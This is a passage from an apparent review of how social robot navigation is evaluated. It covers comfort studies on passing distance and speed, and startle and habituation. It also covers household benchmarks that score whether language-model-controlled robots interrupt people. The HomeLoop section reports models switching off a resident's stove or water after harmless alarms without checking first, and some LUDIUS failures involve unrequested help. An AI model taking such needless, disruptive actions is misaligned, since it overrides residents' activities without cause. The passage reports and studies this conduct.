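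The result contradicts the shape of personal space in Kirby's thesis, which would steer a robot behind a standing person rather than in front. Kirby's shape may still suit people who are walking, since they need free space ahead of them. Neggers and colleagues expect the same.

Passing behind may feel worse because people cannot track the robot. Some participants said they heard it and even felt the floor vibrate, but could not see where it was or where it was going. The effect was larger with Pepper, perhaps because people see a humanoid as a social being that is intruding. This explanation is tentative because different people rated the two robots and the differences between the fitted curves were not statistically significant.

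### Speed and overtaking

In their second experiment on passing distances, Neggers and colleagues had an industrial robot meet or overtake people walking 4.5 metres across a laboratory. The robot met people head-on at 0.35, 0.8, 1.25 and 1.7 metres per second and overtook them at the two highest speeds. The researchers analysed ratings from 21 participants.

People felt less comfortable as the robot's speed increased, particularly when it came towards them. Personal space compliance rises when a robot hurries past someone, so the score improves as comfort falls.

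The slowest speed, 0.35 metres per second, did not fit the pattern. At distances above 0.8 metres, people were less comfortable with the robot at this speed than at 0.8 metres per second. Neggers and colleagues suggest this was partly an effect of the experiment, since participants often had to stand and wait for the slow robot to finish. But waiting for a slow robot can be annoying outside a laboratory too. *Bridging Requirements, Planning, and Evaluation*, a review of social robot navigation, links discomfort to robots that pass too slowly as well as too fast.

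Participants gave overtaking an average comfort rating of 4.55, compared with 5.51 for meeting head-on. Part of this gap arose because only the head-on passes included slow speeds, but overtaking was also less comfortable at the same distance and speed. At 1.25 metres per second, the robot often failed to get past. The participants walked at about one metre per second, so it gained only about a metre on them before they reached the end. Some of the low ratings may therefore be reactions to a robot staying just behind someone's shoulder, as a hospital cart easily could.

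People also disliked it more when the robot overtook them on the right than on the left. The robot drifted about fifteen centimetres to its left during each run, probably because of a wheel problem. This brought it closer to people it overtook on the right, so the drift may explain the difference.

Developers can already use these results in automatic scoring. The same review describes software that turns the experiment's comfort curves into a function of distance and speed. Scoring with that function would be better than using a fixed radius, but it would apply the opinions of 21 mostly young people in a laboratory to everyone a robot meets.

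Researchers can also easily test too narrow a range of speeds. *The Impact of Delivery Robot Speed on Passersby's Perceived Comfort and Safety* (Song, Preuschoff and colleagues, 2025) discusses a limit of 3.6 kilometres per hour in earlier work, which is below a normal walking speed of 5.1. If hardly anyone minds a robot that slow, most ratings are near the top of the scale and the effect of speed is hard to detect.

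### Robots in real crowds

In *Assessing pedestrian responses to autonomous and personal mobility robots*, Wojcikiewicz, Billard and Paez-Granados (2026) analysed recordings from streets and campuses in Lausanne, Austin, Stanford and Seoul, rather than from a laboratory, where people know they are being studied. They compared the distance pedestrians kept from a robot with the distance pedestrians kept from one another.

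When the area was fairly empty, pedestrians left up to 23 centimetres more space around the fastest robots, which moved at about 1.5 metres per second, than around other people. In denser crowds, the difference shrank to five centimetres. The difference was small and inconsistent around a robot that mostly stood still.

In the Lausanne recordings, the robot's speed varied enough to estimate its effect. Outside the densest crowds, each additional metre per second of robot speed was associated with about 0.4 metres more space between the robot and the nearest pedestrian. A pedestrian's own speed mattered much less.

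This fits the laboratory results on speed and comes from thousands of people who were not rating anything. But the recordings do not isolate speed as the cause, because the robots also looked different and worked in different places, and the one in Lausanne had a person riding on it. Wojcikiewicz and colleagues acknowledge all of this. They also measured only the space that was left, so the distance includes any room that pedestrians made by stepping aside. A large distance may therefore mean that people were wary of the robot.

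### Posture and predictability

In *Would You Mind Me if I Pass by You?*, Senft, Satake and Kanda (2020) tested whether a robot could pass people more politely in a narrow shop aisle, where it has little choice about how far it stays from them. They first observed 54 encounters in which two people squeezed past each other in a mock shop. In 99 of the 108 movements, the person stepped aside, kept moving forward and turned their body just before the two met. The person playing the shop clerk usually turned first.

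The researchers then had 23 participants shop in aisles 95 centimetres wide while a robot with a humanlike upper body came the other way. The robot was 54 centimetres wide, so it left at most 41 centimetres for the person to pass, about the width of a person's shoulders. It always moved aside, but the researchers varied whether it turned its body towards the person as they passed and whether it kept moving or stopped.

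Participants rated the robot as warmer and more likeable when it turned. The robot was nearly round, so turning freed hardly any space and would leave a distance score almost unchanged. Participants must have liked what the turn seemed to express. Some described the turning robot as kind or welcoming, but others felt that it was watching them. Participants also rated the robot as warmer, but not more likeable, when it kept moving, and some thought it was in a hurry.

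During development, Senft and colleagues noticed that sideways wobbles as small as five centimetres could make people feel pressured in a narrow space. Such a wobble would barely affect minimum distance or personal space compliance, but it makes the robot's next movement harder to predict. Wobbles may also partly explain why Jafari and colleagues' volunteers rated a robot's movement as less smooth.

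Predictability also seems to matter when paths cross at an angle. According to *Comfortable crossing strategies for robots*, which describes two experiments, people were most comfortable when the robot either kept going straight or stopped. They were less comfortable when they had to leave their own path.

Neggers and colleagues suggest that people who meet a robot head-on may be annoyed if it makes them do all the avoiding, and the robot in the shop always made room. A robot is easier to deal with if it chooses early whether to move aside and sticks to that choice. In a corridor, moving over early shows which side the robot is taking. At a crossing, a late swerve could take it into the path that the person has just chosen. No experiment here compared the two situations directly.

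### Startle

None of these experiments were designed to startle anyone. Jafari and colleagues' volunteers walked towards a robot they could see, while Neggers and colleagues' participants stood still and knew that a robot was about to pass. Disliking a robot one can hear but not see is different from being startled by a robot one didn't know was there.

The preference for a robot passing in front could reverse when a person is absorbed in a task. Neggers and colleagues point out that such a person might never notice a robot behind them but might be startled by one that suddenly appeared in view. The woman reading a letter in the hallway is absorbed in this way, so ratings from attentive participants are a poor guide to which side would suit her.

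In 2007, Sisbot and colleagues published a motion planner that was one of the earliest formal attempts to keep robots from startling people. As Neggers and colleagues describe it, the planner penalizes places close to a person who is standing or sitting still, as well as places that person cannot see. It also discourages routes on which the robot would suddenly emerge from behind an obstacle.

Suppose the shortest route to a kitchen is six metres long and takes the robot behind a woman for two metres, while a route in front of her is seven metres long. A planner that minimises only length sends the robot behind her. If the planner adds a one-metre penalty for every metre travelled out of her sight, the route behind her counts as eight metres and the robot goes in front.

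Visibility is a better measure than distance because it depends on what the person could notice. But a robot can be in someone's field of view without their noticing it. If the woman is looking down at her letter, the planner treats the route in front of her as safe from surprise when it may not be. A better penalty would start high and fall only after she looked up at the robot.

Where the robot starts may matter too. *Humans and robots need to learn to understand each other* (2023), Eindhoven University of Technology's summary of Neggers's doctoral research, states that a robot is less predictable when it starts moving where people can't see it. An example would be a cleaning robot that sets off from a dock behind someone's chair.

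Sound makes the problem harder because the same noise can warn one person and irritate another. The participants who felt the floor vibrate might have preferred a quieter robot, but they would have had even less idea where a silent one was. None of the passing experiments described here varied the robot's loudness, so they cannot show how much noise is best.

Researchers can measure startle in several ways, and each one leaves something out:

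- Questionnaires can reveal what a person minded, but only after the event. A comfort rating of 3 could mean that the robot startled them, crowded them or simply looked unpleasant.
- Skin conductance rises when the sweat glands become active, and electrodes on the fingers can detect this within a few seconds. It also rises with effort or pleasant excitement, and the responses to two events close together can merge.
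- Heart rate can increase after a fright, but walking increases it too, and paying attention to something new can briefly slow it down.
- Flinching is the quickest sign. Electrodes near the eye can pick up a startled blink within about a tenth of a second, and cameras can record larger movements. But people blink at sudden noises that they do not mind much.

A direct test could combine these measures. Participants would do something absorbing, such as sorting papers, while a robot came round a corner at unpredictable times, sometimes quietly and sometimes with a warning sound. The researchers would record blinks and ask about annoyance afterwards. They would also have a person come round the same corner, to find out whether the robot startled participants more than a person did.

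Wojcikiewicz and colleagues searched their recordings for sudden reactions, defined as a turn of more than 45 degrees or a change in speed of more than two kilometres per hour within a second. They found no significant difference between encounters with robots and with people. This is good evidence that robots did not make walkers swerve violently, but weak evidence about startle, because they counted an encounter only if the robot was roughly ahead of the walker. They also excluded people who were standing still from the movement analysis, and smoothed each path in a way that would hide a brief flinch.

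### Habituation and individual differences

People may react less strongly to a robot as they meet it repeatedly. This effect, called habituation, matters in a home, where the same people meet the same robot every day. Wojcikiewicz and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people who had already met a robot stood closer to it.

Neggers and colleagues' corridor experiment shows how hard habituation is to measure. The robot, Pepper, passed people at increasing distances in the first half of the session and at decreasing distances in the second. Average ratings fell from 6.19 in the first half to 5.64 in the second, whereas habituation alone should have raised them. People probably compared each pass with the one before, so a robot that kept coming closer seemed worse. Any habituation during the half-hour was too weak to offset this.

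Comfort ratings might rise over several weeks because the robot has become less of a nuisance, or because people have stopped expecting it to behave better or have learned to keep out of its way. A researcher would need to track what people do as well as how they rate the robot.

People also differ in how comfortable they feel, most of all when the robot is close. In the corridor experiment, the standard deviation of the comfort ratings was 1.75 at half a metre and 0.64 at 1.1 metres. Nearly everyone was comfortable at 1.1 metres, but at half a metre some people hardly minded and others strongly disliked it. A minimum distance based on the average rating would therefore be too close for the most sensitive people.

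It is hard to predict who will be uncomfortable near a robot. Among the people who stood still while a robot passed, older participants were slightly more comfortable, but the older people in Torta and colleagues' experiment kept an approaching robot unusually far away. Wojcikiewicz and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 27 studies in which gender, the robot's general appearance and whether the person or the robot approached had small or inconsistent effects. Such studies are also hard to combine. Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) note in *Data for: How much distance do humans keep towards robots?* that they had to get some of the information for their own meta-analysis by email or estimate it from figures and text.

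### Feeling safe and being safe

Some people feel in danger when they are not. When the robot in the narrow aisle kept moving without turning its body, some of Senft and colleagues' participants said they had almost bumped into it. The robot would have stopped if it had come too close, but they had no way to know that. A collision count would correctly omit the encounter, even though the participants found it unpleasant. An earlier and more visible slowdown might have helped them, but better brakes would not have.

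People can also feel safer than they are, especially in a laboratory. In the experiment on speed, participants were not allowed to cross a line of tape on the floor between them and the robot's path. They could reasonably assume that the researchers would not let the robot hit them, so their ratings may understate how unsafe people feel when a fast robot passes them in a hospital corridor with no tape to separate them.

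The volunteers in Jafari and colleagues' study were at least as comfortable with the remote-controlled robot at 2.8 metres per second as with the slower robot that steered by social forces. But at that speed, a robot has four times as much energy in a collision as at 1.4 metres per second, and it needs more room to stop. Smooth movement may have made the fast robot feel safer without making it less dangerous, so a developer who relied only on comfort ratings could choose the robot that would do more harm.

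## Interrupted activities in simulated homes

A woman on a sofa is watching a television three metres away when a robot stops two metres in front of her. The robot is outside her personal space if the threshold is a metre or less. If it is half a metre wide and tall enough to reach the picture, it hides a strip 0.75 metres wide on a screen 1.2 metres wide. Moving 65 centimetres to one side would clear the picture and take the robot only ten centimetres further from her. A distance score hardly changes between the two positions, although the robot blocks her view in only one of them.

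Distance is also a weak measure of whether a robot disrupts other activities. A robot can interrupt a conversation from two metres away, or wake a sleeper from the other side of a closed bedroom door.

### Activity spaces and conversations

The floor between the woman and her television is an activity space, the area a person needs kept clear to continue an activity. *A Survey on Human-aware Robot Navigation* (2021) distinguishes this from an affordance space, where an activity could take place but has not started. The distinction matters for where robots wait, because a robot parked in front of a switched-off television is in nobody's way until someone sits down to watch.

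A conversation has an activity space too. *Socially reactive navigation models for mobile robots in dynamic environments* (2023) credits Adam Kendon with the idea of the facing formation, or F-formation. According to *Detecting socially interacting groups using f-formation* (2021), people are in an F-formation when they hold positions that give them all equal, direct and exclusive access to the space between them. This shared space is called the O-space. The people stand in a narrow ring around it, the P-space, and outsiders belong in the R-space beyond. A stranger who walks through the O-space interrupts the conversation, however far apart the speakers are.

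A robot can estimate the O-space from where people stand and which way they face. One simple method takes the point 0.8 metres in front of each person. If two people face each other 1.6 metres apart, their points coincide and the O-space lies around that spot. If two strangers stand side by side at the same distance, facing a lift door, their points are 1.6 metres apart and there is no shared space. The method wrongly finds an O-space between two silent passengers who sit opposite each other on a train, so a robot would also need to detect speech or gestures.

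Many robots plan their routes on a cost map, a floor plan that gives each cell a penalty for crossing it. Singamaneni and colleagues found that most planners that consider how people use objects mark the area between person and object with a fixed shape, such as a trapezoid or a circle, to keep the robot out. A planner can also add a penalty for each metre travelled in front of a television that someone is watching, much as Sisbot and colleagues' planner does for places out of a person's sight. If the direct route crosses one such metre and the route behind the sofa is three metres longer, the robot goes behind the sofa when the penalty is equivalent to more than three metres of travel. If the sofa stands against the wall, the robot can still cross in front of the television, whereas a complete ban would leave it stuck.

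*Efficient and Robust Pedestrian Detection using Deep Learning for Human-Aware Navigation* (2016) includes a simulated test of this kind, in which a robot carrying an object across a room has to pass between a seated person and a TV. When several penalties apply to the same spot, the planner uses only the highest. A spot with a penalty of 0.6 for being close to the viewer and 0.8 for blocking the screen therefore gets 0.8 rather than the sum, 1.4. This keeps penalties from adding up until the robot can't move, but if the planner also applies the rule across people, blocking five people's view carries no higher penalty than blocking one person's.

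The size of the cost depends on what the designer wants to protect. *Efficient Multi-Band Temporal Video Filter for Reducing Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) describes a map that adds the same cost where cameras detect human activity as it does for static objects. It adds that a lower cost would be reasonable because people can move. That is a fair argument about collisions, but preventing interruptions calls for a higher cost around people than around static objects, because a person who has to move may lose track of what they were doing.

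### What a simulator has to record

A cost map helps a robot avoid interrupting people, but it does not measure whether the robot succeeded. To measure that, a simulator has to give the simulated person a task with steps, let the robot delay or undo a step, and record the time or progress the person loses.

A man baking bread in thirty-second steps loses ten seconds if a robot blocks the tap for that long. If the robot asks him a question while he is counting spoonfuls of yeast and he loses count, he may have to throw out the mixture and repeat two steps. That takes another minute, plus the time he needs to get back into the task, which is called the resumption cost. A simulator could measure all of these delays as the extra time the task takes with the robot present, the measure Tan and colleagues use for pedestrians.

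That measure fails for activities whose end the robot cannot delay. A film ends at the same time whether or not a robot blocks the screen, so the simulator would instead have to count the minutes the screen is blocked. For a sleeping person, it would have to count how many times they wake.

Dong and colleagues also simulate people running on treadmills and talking on the phone, and RoboHD includes a person chopping vegetables, but these benchmarks do not score how a robot's approach affects the activity. Three newer household benchmarks go further.

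### Helping without interrupting

In *Assistance Without Interruption*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) give the simulated person a complete sequence of steps. Their benchmark, NIABench, tests whether a robot can help someone without being asked and without interrupting them. To cut a tomato, for example, the person finds it, takes it to the sink, washes it, takes it to the counter, fetches a knife and cuts it. A robot could help by fetching the knife while the person is at the sink.

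Each episode is a text record with four main parts:

- the room, which is a kitchen, bedroom, living room or bathroom;
- the person's actions, in order;
- the actions available to the robot;
- labels that give the best action for the robot and the step at which it should act.

A language model drafted 2,000 training episodes, and three researchers checked and labelled them. Seven further tasks are used for testing. Zhang, Bai and colleagues gave the robot no camera images because they wanted to study its choice of action and timing without perception errors.

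Three quarters of the episodes contain one opportunity to help, and a fifth contain two. The robot should do nothing in only one episode in twenty. In a real home, doing nothing would probably be right most of the time, since people rarely need a robot's help during an evening. A system trained on these episodes therefore has few examples of when to leave people alone.

The benchmark has three scores. Selection accuracy is how often the robot's first choice matches the label. Steps saved is the number of simulator steps the person takes alone, minus the number with the robot's help. Success is how often the task is complete at the end. Zhang, Bai and colleagues' own system, which ranks combinations of step and action, matched the label 81.3 per cent of the time and saved 29.4 steps on average. GPT-4 on its own managed 44.7 per cent and 9.9 steps. The results for their system vary by activity:

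| Person's activity | Choices that match the label | Steps saved | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting a tomato | 96% | 29 | 99% |
| Toasting bread | 86% | 38 | 95% |
| Showering | 94% | 38 | 96% |
| Watching television | 73% | 16 | 98% |
| Working | 67% | 37 | 95% |
| Studying | 76% | 35 | 89% |
| Sleeping | 77% | 13 | 93% |

The system was least accurate with people who were working, studying, sleeping or watching television, when an approach is most likely to be unwelcome. Its accuracy averaged 73 per cent for these four activities and 92 per cent for the other three. The success rate hardly reflects these mistakes. When the person was working, a third of the system's choices differed from the label, but 95 per cent of runs succeeded.

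None of the three scores measures whether a wrong choice disturbed the person, because the benchmark rules out interruption. The robot follows what Zhang, Bai and colleagues call a "non-blocking protocol", under which it does not take objects or space that the person needs, and acts alongside the person or between their steps. The person follows the script. A robot that walked in front of the television to fetch a blanket could earn credit for the steps it saved without losing any for blocking the person's view of the film.

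This is a sensible way to study which help is useful. To measure interruption as well, the designers could drop the protocol, let the robot take the knife just before the person reaches for it, and count the extra steps that follow. The number of steps saved would then be negative whenever the robot's interruptions added more steps than its help removed.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues also had a real robot place a bin beside someone slicing an apple. They report that the robot did not interrupt the person, but they give no measurement of interruption. Someone who looks up to check on an approaching robot is briefly distracted, even if they keep slicing.

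### Knocking, waiting and staying out

Simulated residents who can object make it easier to see when a robot is unwelcome. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests language models that control a household robot with commands such as speak, move, knock and pick up. Its 750 scored episodes span six simulated weeks. Another language model plays the residents. In a check of two systems' runs, this model chose a prewritten reaction 84 per cent of the time, made up a new one 10 per cent of the time and otherwise stayed silent.

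GPT-6 Astra passed 83.5 per cent of the episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 82.0 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 80.3 per cent. The best open model, Kimi K3, passed 69.3 per cent, and the much older GPT-4o passed 24.3 per cent. Some failures did not involve interrupting anyone. Many episodes test whether the robot remembers a favourite drink or can comfort someone, and GPT-4o often failed because it wrote a reply without issuing the command to speak.

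Most of the benchmark concerns what the robot says or which object it brings, but some of the situations involve movement or timing:

- **A closed door.** A household rule requires the robot to knock and get permission before it enters an occupied private room. If the resident doesn't want it inside, it has to ask its question from the doorway.
- **A work call.** Another rule forbids the robot to speak to someone on a work call. To offer this person tea, it has to wait at the door until the call ends.
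- **An occupied bathroom.** On its way to clean, the robot sees someone inside and has to stop before the door.
- **A blocked doorway.** A resident is standing in a doorway, talking on the phone. The robot has to ask to get past and then finish its errand. It fails if it forces its way through or waits for ever.
- **A pause in a conversation.** Two residents fall silent for three seconds, and the robot has to stay out of it.

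The rules can conflict. One says a robot must not speak to a resident on a work call, but in Kim and colleagues' model answer for the blocked doorway, the robot apologises for interrupting a call and asks to squeeze past. Either can be right, depending on how urgent the call and the errand are, though a real resident might still prefer the robot to wait another half-minute.

A simulator can score several of these situations without interpreting anyone's words. Its log records the robot's room, its position and the order of its actions, which is enough to show whether it knocked before entering. Such checks alone are enough to score 272 of the 450 episodes in the three general household weeks. They are clearly better than measuring distance, because a robot can stand in the same place whether or not it knocked.

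Kim and colleagues do not publish separate results for movement, however. They group results by social skill, and the skill that covers knocking also covers which jug the robot may use to pour water. The blocked doorway belongs to "negotiation and persuasion", which also includes disputes between residents over the air conditioning. That skill is one of the three weakest, with average pass rates between 63 and 68 per cent for six leading models.

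The robot's route also matters little, because the checks cover where the robot is and what it does, not whether it crossed someone's line of sight on the way. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator leaves out motor control and cannot test fine timing. They also acknowledge that turn-based responses and separate still images limit how well it can represent an activity in progress.

Most of the six strongest commercial models failed in a case much like that of the woman reading a letter, by bringing a resident called Emily her cup while she was reading. A distance score could not detect this mistake, because the robot has to come within arm's reach to hand over the cup whether or not Emily wants it. In episodes about unrequested help, roughly 40 per cent of the models' failures came from offering help or joining a conversation that did not include the robot.

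A robot can also fail by not interrupting. In one episode, a doorbell rang and all six models sent the robot to the door, but the episode required it to turn off the television so that Arthur, another resident, could answer the door himself.

### Switching off someone's dinner

*HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats interruption as something a robot can do to an appliance. The robot is connected to the home's cameras, sensors and devices. When a smoke alarm goes off in the kitchen, the cause may be an overheating pan, a fire, a faulty sensor or a resident cooking.

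If someone is cooking, the stove has to stay on at every step of the episode. A robot that turns it off for one second fails, even if it turns the stove back on. The simulator therefore includes a basic form of an activity that the robot can interrupt, and it records the interruption. The record is the same whether the stove was off for a second or long enough to ruin the meal.

ElMallah and colleagues ran six models twice on each of 20 tasks, and 122 of the 240 episodes failed. In 42 of the failures, the model took a forbidden action, and in 16 it left out a required intervention. The forbidden actions include needless emergency calls and shutting off the water after a harmless spill, so they are not all interruptions of someone's activity.

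The ratio of 42 to 16 also depends on how many tasks offer each kind of mistake. A more direct comparison is how often the models switched off the stove or the water when the hazard was real and when it was not:

| Model | Real hazard (6 episodes) | Harmless cause or faulty sensor (8 episodes) | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 | 8 | 0.5 s |
| Luna 6 | 6 | 8 | 0.6 s |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 6 | 6 | 0.7 s |
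| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 | 6 | 24.8 s |
| Sonnet 5 | 6 | 5 | 22.7 s |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4 | 1 | 16.9 s |

Altogether, the models intervened in 34 of 36 episodes with a real hazard and 34 of 48 without one. Some of the needless interventions broke no rule, since the robot is allowed to turn off the stove after a faulty smoke alarm. But apart from Gemma, the models behaved much the same whatever caused the alarm.

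Astra switched off the stove about half a second after the alarm, before taking a picture, and identified the cook about fifteen seconds later. An overheating pan in this simulator catches fire 170 seconds after the alarm, so looking first would have used less than a tenth of the available time. Sonnet and Qwen took a picture before every such intervention, but they still intervened in more than half of the episodes that had no real hazard.

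Gemma showed restraint in the main house, but it also made only one of the 20 emergency calls that the tasks required there. ElMallah and colleagues then tested it in eight other homes, and in seven it turned off the stove while a resident was cooking. A good result in one home is therefore weak evidence that a robot will avoid interrupting people in another.

A needless intervention and a missed emergency both count as one failed episode, which ElMallah and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Most residents would accept a few cold dinners to prevent one fire. A designer could give the fire a much larger penalty, but that might reward a robot for switching off the stove at every alarm, even when it has enough time to check first. A better score would subtract a few points for each needless interruption and many for real damage, so that the robot scored highest by checking first whenever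 it safely could.

### Noise through a closed door

In another HomeLoop task, a resident's watch reports a fall while the resident is asleep in bed. The robot has to get a picture of the resident and must not call the emergency services. The task doesn't check whether the resident wakes up. HomeLoop's detector cannot find a person lying in a dark room, so a robot might turn on the bedroom light and still pass, though this would wake many real sleepers.

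LUDIUS includes one rule about noise at night: the robot may not use speakers between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., so it has to show the news with captions and no sound. Its simulator also limits how far the robot's voice carries, to the same room or a few steps through an open door. A simulator could treat motor noise in a similar way. In open air, sound from a small source drops like this:

level at distance d = level at one metre − 20 × log₁₀(d)

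In open air, robot noise of 60 decibels at one metre falls to 54 at two metres and 48 at four. Indoors, the noise falls less with distance because walls reflect sound, though a closed door blocks some of it. The simulator could model these effects and count an awakening whenever the noise at the bed passed a threshold.

The threshold would be as hard to choose as the radius of personal space. Some people sleep more lightly than others, and a sudden clunk may wake someone who sleeps through a steady hum. A robot that takes the hallway to avoid crossing in front of a television may also have to pass a bedroom door, so its route planner has to weigh blocking the screen against waking someone.

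### Whose judgement the score contains

Once someone has chosen a threshold, a distance score can be computed from geometry alone, but an interruption score requires someone to decide what the robot should have done in each situation. Bringing Emily the cup of tea counts as a mistake because the episode treats her reading as a reason to stay away, though someone else who was reading might welcome the tea.

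For LUDIUS, GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the weekly plans, the dialogue, the residents' reactions and the scoring criteria, and human reviewers then checked them. Another model plays the residents, and a third judges the replies that simple checks cannot score. Kim and colleagues compared this judge with three human annotators on 50 scoring items, and it agreed with the majority on 46. Because the sample is small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 81 to 97 per cent.

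The annotators did not live in the home, and they judged whether the robot's reply met the written criteria, not whether the criteria were right. Suppose the judge applies the criteria correctly 92 per cent of the time, but residents agree with the criteria in only 70 per cent of situations. If the errors are independent, the judge's verdict matches the residents' wishes about 67 per cent of the time. A perfect judge would raise this only to 70 per cent, so better criteria would help much more than a better judge.

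Residents could supply some of the criteria. Kim and colleagues took 11 episodes and reversed the household rules, for example by having the robot serve children before elders. Models that had passed under the original rule also passed under the reversed one in 56 of 57 cases. Current models can evidently follow a household's stated preference even when it is unusual. A benchmark could therefore include one version of Emily who has asked for tea at four o'clock and another who has asked not to be disturbed while reading, and score the robot differently for bringing each of them tea. Real residents don't state every preference in advance, so researchers would still need to interrupt some real people while they read and ask whether they minded.

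## Why a robot that never collides can still intrude

A robot can avoid every collision and still intrude, either by passing as close to people as the scoring allows or by continuing on its path until they move out of the way. Both can happen even when its sensors and planning work correctly.

### The shortest safe path nearly touches

Suppose a robot's goal is six metres away, and a person is standing halfway along the straight line to it. The person's radius is 0.3 metres and the robot's is 0.25, so they touch when their centres are 0.55 metres apart. The robot drives straight to a point beside the person, turns, and drives straight to its goal. If that point is h metres from the original line, the path is 2 × √(9 + h²) metres long.

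The smallest distance between the two centres, d, is 3h / √(9 + h²). Solving for h and substituting it into the first formula gives the length of the path for any closest distance:

length = 18 / √(9 − d²)

| Gap between surfaces | Distance between centres | Path length | Extra distance | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 m | 0.56 m | 6.11 m | 0.11 m | 0.98 |
| 0.45 m | 1.00 m | 6.36 m | 0.36 m | 0.94 |
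| 1.20 m | 1.75 m | 7.39 m | 1.39 m | 0.81 |

A collision penalty is zero in all three rows, so the robot takes the shortest path, which passes one centimetre from the person. Making the penalty a thousand times larger would not change that choice. A robot that can follow a smooth curve needs only 1.05 extra metres to leave the widest gap, but the path with the narrowest gap is still the shortest.

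Widening the gap between a robot and a person from zero to ten centimetres adds about four centimetres to the robot's path, while widening it from 1.10 to 1.20 metres adds twenty. A robot that skims past someone in an open hall therefore saves very little distance.

### Noisy sensors and weak penalties

A real robot does not know exactly where a person is, so it has a reason to leave a margin. Suppose its errors in locating the person follow a bell curve, and the designer counts a collision as ten metres of extra travel. If the standard deviation is ten centimetres, the path with the lowest expected total distance, including that penalty, leaves a gap of 29 centimetres. With five centimetres, the best gap is 16, and with one centimetre it is only 4. If avoiding contact is the robot's only reason to keep away, it will pass closer to people when its sensor is more accurate.

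Febbraro, Rollo and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Error-Tightened MPC for Socially Compliant Crowd Navigation*, describe a controller that sets its margin by how wrong its recent predictions were:

margin = √(average squared error / ε)

With ε set at 0.05, a typical error of ten centimetres gives a margin of 45 centimetres. Febbraro and colleagues tested this in 300 pairs of simulated runs past a moving cube. The margin reduced runs with contact from 30 to 4 and raised the average closest clearance from 0.99 to 1.24 metres. The robot took 0.68 seconds longer on average.

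This is a good trade for safety, and it happens to leave more space. But a woman standing still to read a letter is easier to predict than someone pacing, so the robot would tend to leave her less room. It would still keep some margin to allow for errors in predicting its own path.

A distance penalty gives the robot a reason to leave room even when it knows exactly where everyone is. Suppose the robot in the six-metre example pays a penalty for every metre by which its gap falls short of 0.45 metres, and the designer expresses this penalty as extra travel:

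- Below 0.39 metres of travel per missing metre, the penalty has no effect and the robot still skims past.
- At 0.5, it leaves a gap of 14 centimetres.
- At 0.8 or more, it leaves the full 45 centimetres.

A penalty for closeness to people changes the robot's path only if it outweighs the distance the robot saves by passing closer.

### Obstacles with and without personal space

Febbraro and colleagues also compared two ways of representing people in a simulated crowd. The robot either treated pedestrians as ordinary obstacles or tried to stay out of a personal space around each of them, whose size depends on the relative speed of the robot and the person. At half a metre per second or more, this space extends 1.5 metres to the sides and behind, and 2.25 metres ahead. The robot in the six-metre example would need the widest of the three detours to keep its edge 1.5 metres from the middle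 of the person's body.

The pedestrians came from HuNavSim 2.0, and Febbraro and colleagues ran 20 scenarios for each crowd size. They measured the share of time during which the robot overlapped anyone's personal space:

| Pedestrians | Treated as ordinary obstacles | Treated as people with personal space |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11.95% | 1.35% |
| 8 | 19.78% | 1.82% |
| 16 | 33.56% | 3.04% |

When the robot treated people as ordinary obstacles, it entered someone's personal space in all 59 usable runs (a simulator failure spoiled the sixtieth), for a total of 927.80 seconds. When it modelled personal space, it entered someone's space in 32 of 60 runs, for a total of 110.36 seconds. The estimated recorded time per run was about 69 seconds in the first version and 87 in the second, so keeping away from people probably made the journeys longer.

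Febbraro and colleagues do not report how many of the crowd runs included a collision. Their result shows how much a robot can intrude when it treats people as ordinary obstacles, but it doesn't show whether the robot avoided touching anyone. The 30 and 4 runs with contact come from the separate test with the cube, so they don't measure contact with the crowd.

The pedestrians' paths also differed between the two versions, even though the scenarios started from the same settings, but this is unlikely to explain a roughly tenfold difference at every crowd size. A more serious problem is that the score uses the same shape of personal space that the second version of the robot was designed to avoid. That version's advantage would probably shrink if the researchers scored both versions with a different shape or asked people how they felt.

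### When the person does the avoiding

If the person in the six-metre example steps aside, the robot can drive straight ahead. Its path efficiency rises to 1 and it still has no collision, so it scores better than if it had gone round. A robot that trains among people who avoid it can learn to rely on them to move out of its way. It can't learn this in one of Chen and colleagues' settings, where the robot is invisible to the people.

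Probst, Wenzel and Dasi (2025), in *Responsibility and Engagement*, propose a way to measure who did the avoiding. For each pair, such as a robot and a pedestrian, the calculation works like this:

1. Predict how close their centres will come if both keep their current speed and direction.
2. Divide that distance by the sum of their radii and subtract the result from 1. This gives the conflict potential, which is 1 for a dead-centre collision and 0 if they will miss each other.
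3. Multiply it by a weight that rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the twelve seconds before their closest approach. The result is the conflict.
4. Work out what the conflict would be if one of them had not just changed speed or direction. The difference is that party's contribution.
5. Add up each party's reductions and divide by all the conflict that arose. This share is the party's responsibility. The same calculation for increases gives its engagement.

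Some conflict builds up only because two people keep walking towards each other, and some remains when they are closest. The calculation attributes both to "time" rather than to either of them.

Suppose a robot and a pedestrian each have a radius of half a metre and are on course to pass with their centres 0.4 metres apart. The conflict potential is 0.6. Six seconds before they meet, when the weight is 0.5, the robot turns enough to halve the potential, a weighted reduction of 0.15. Three seconds later, when the weight is 0.75, the pedestrian removes the other half, a weighted reduction of 0.225. The robot gets 40 per cent of the responsibility and the pedestrian 60, although each removed the same amount of conflict potential.

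Probst and colleagues acknowledge that early reactions count for less. This is awkward for a training target, because a robot could increase its share by turning later, which would give people less time to see which way it was going.

In one simulation, a robot moving at one metre per second catches up with a woman, Alice, who is walking at half that speed. The robot ignores her, and she jumps out of its way, so she bears 100 per cent of the responsibility for avoiding the collision. The robot would still get a perfect score on a test that measured only contact. Alice jumps partly because the social force model that controls her lets her react to something she cannot see. A real pedestrian might stay where she was and get hit.

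In another version, Alice does not react and the robot goes round her, so it gets 100 per cent of the responsibility for avoiding a collision. Probst and colleagues then double both radii to one metre, which creates a conflict whenever the two centres will come within two metres of each other. For the same path, the robot now gets only 64 per cent of the responsibility for respecting Alice's personal space. The other 36 per cent goes to time, because the robot was still too close when it passed her.

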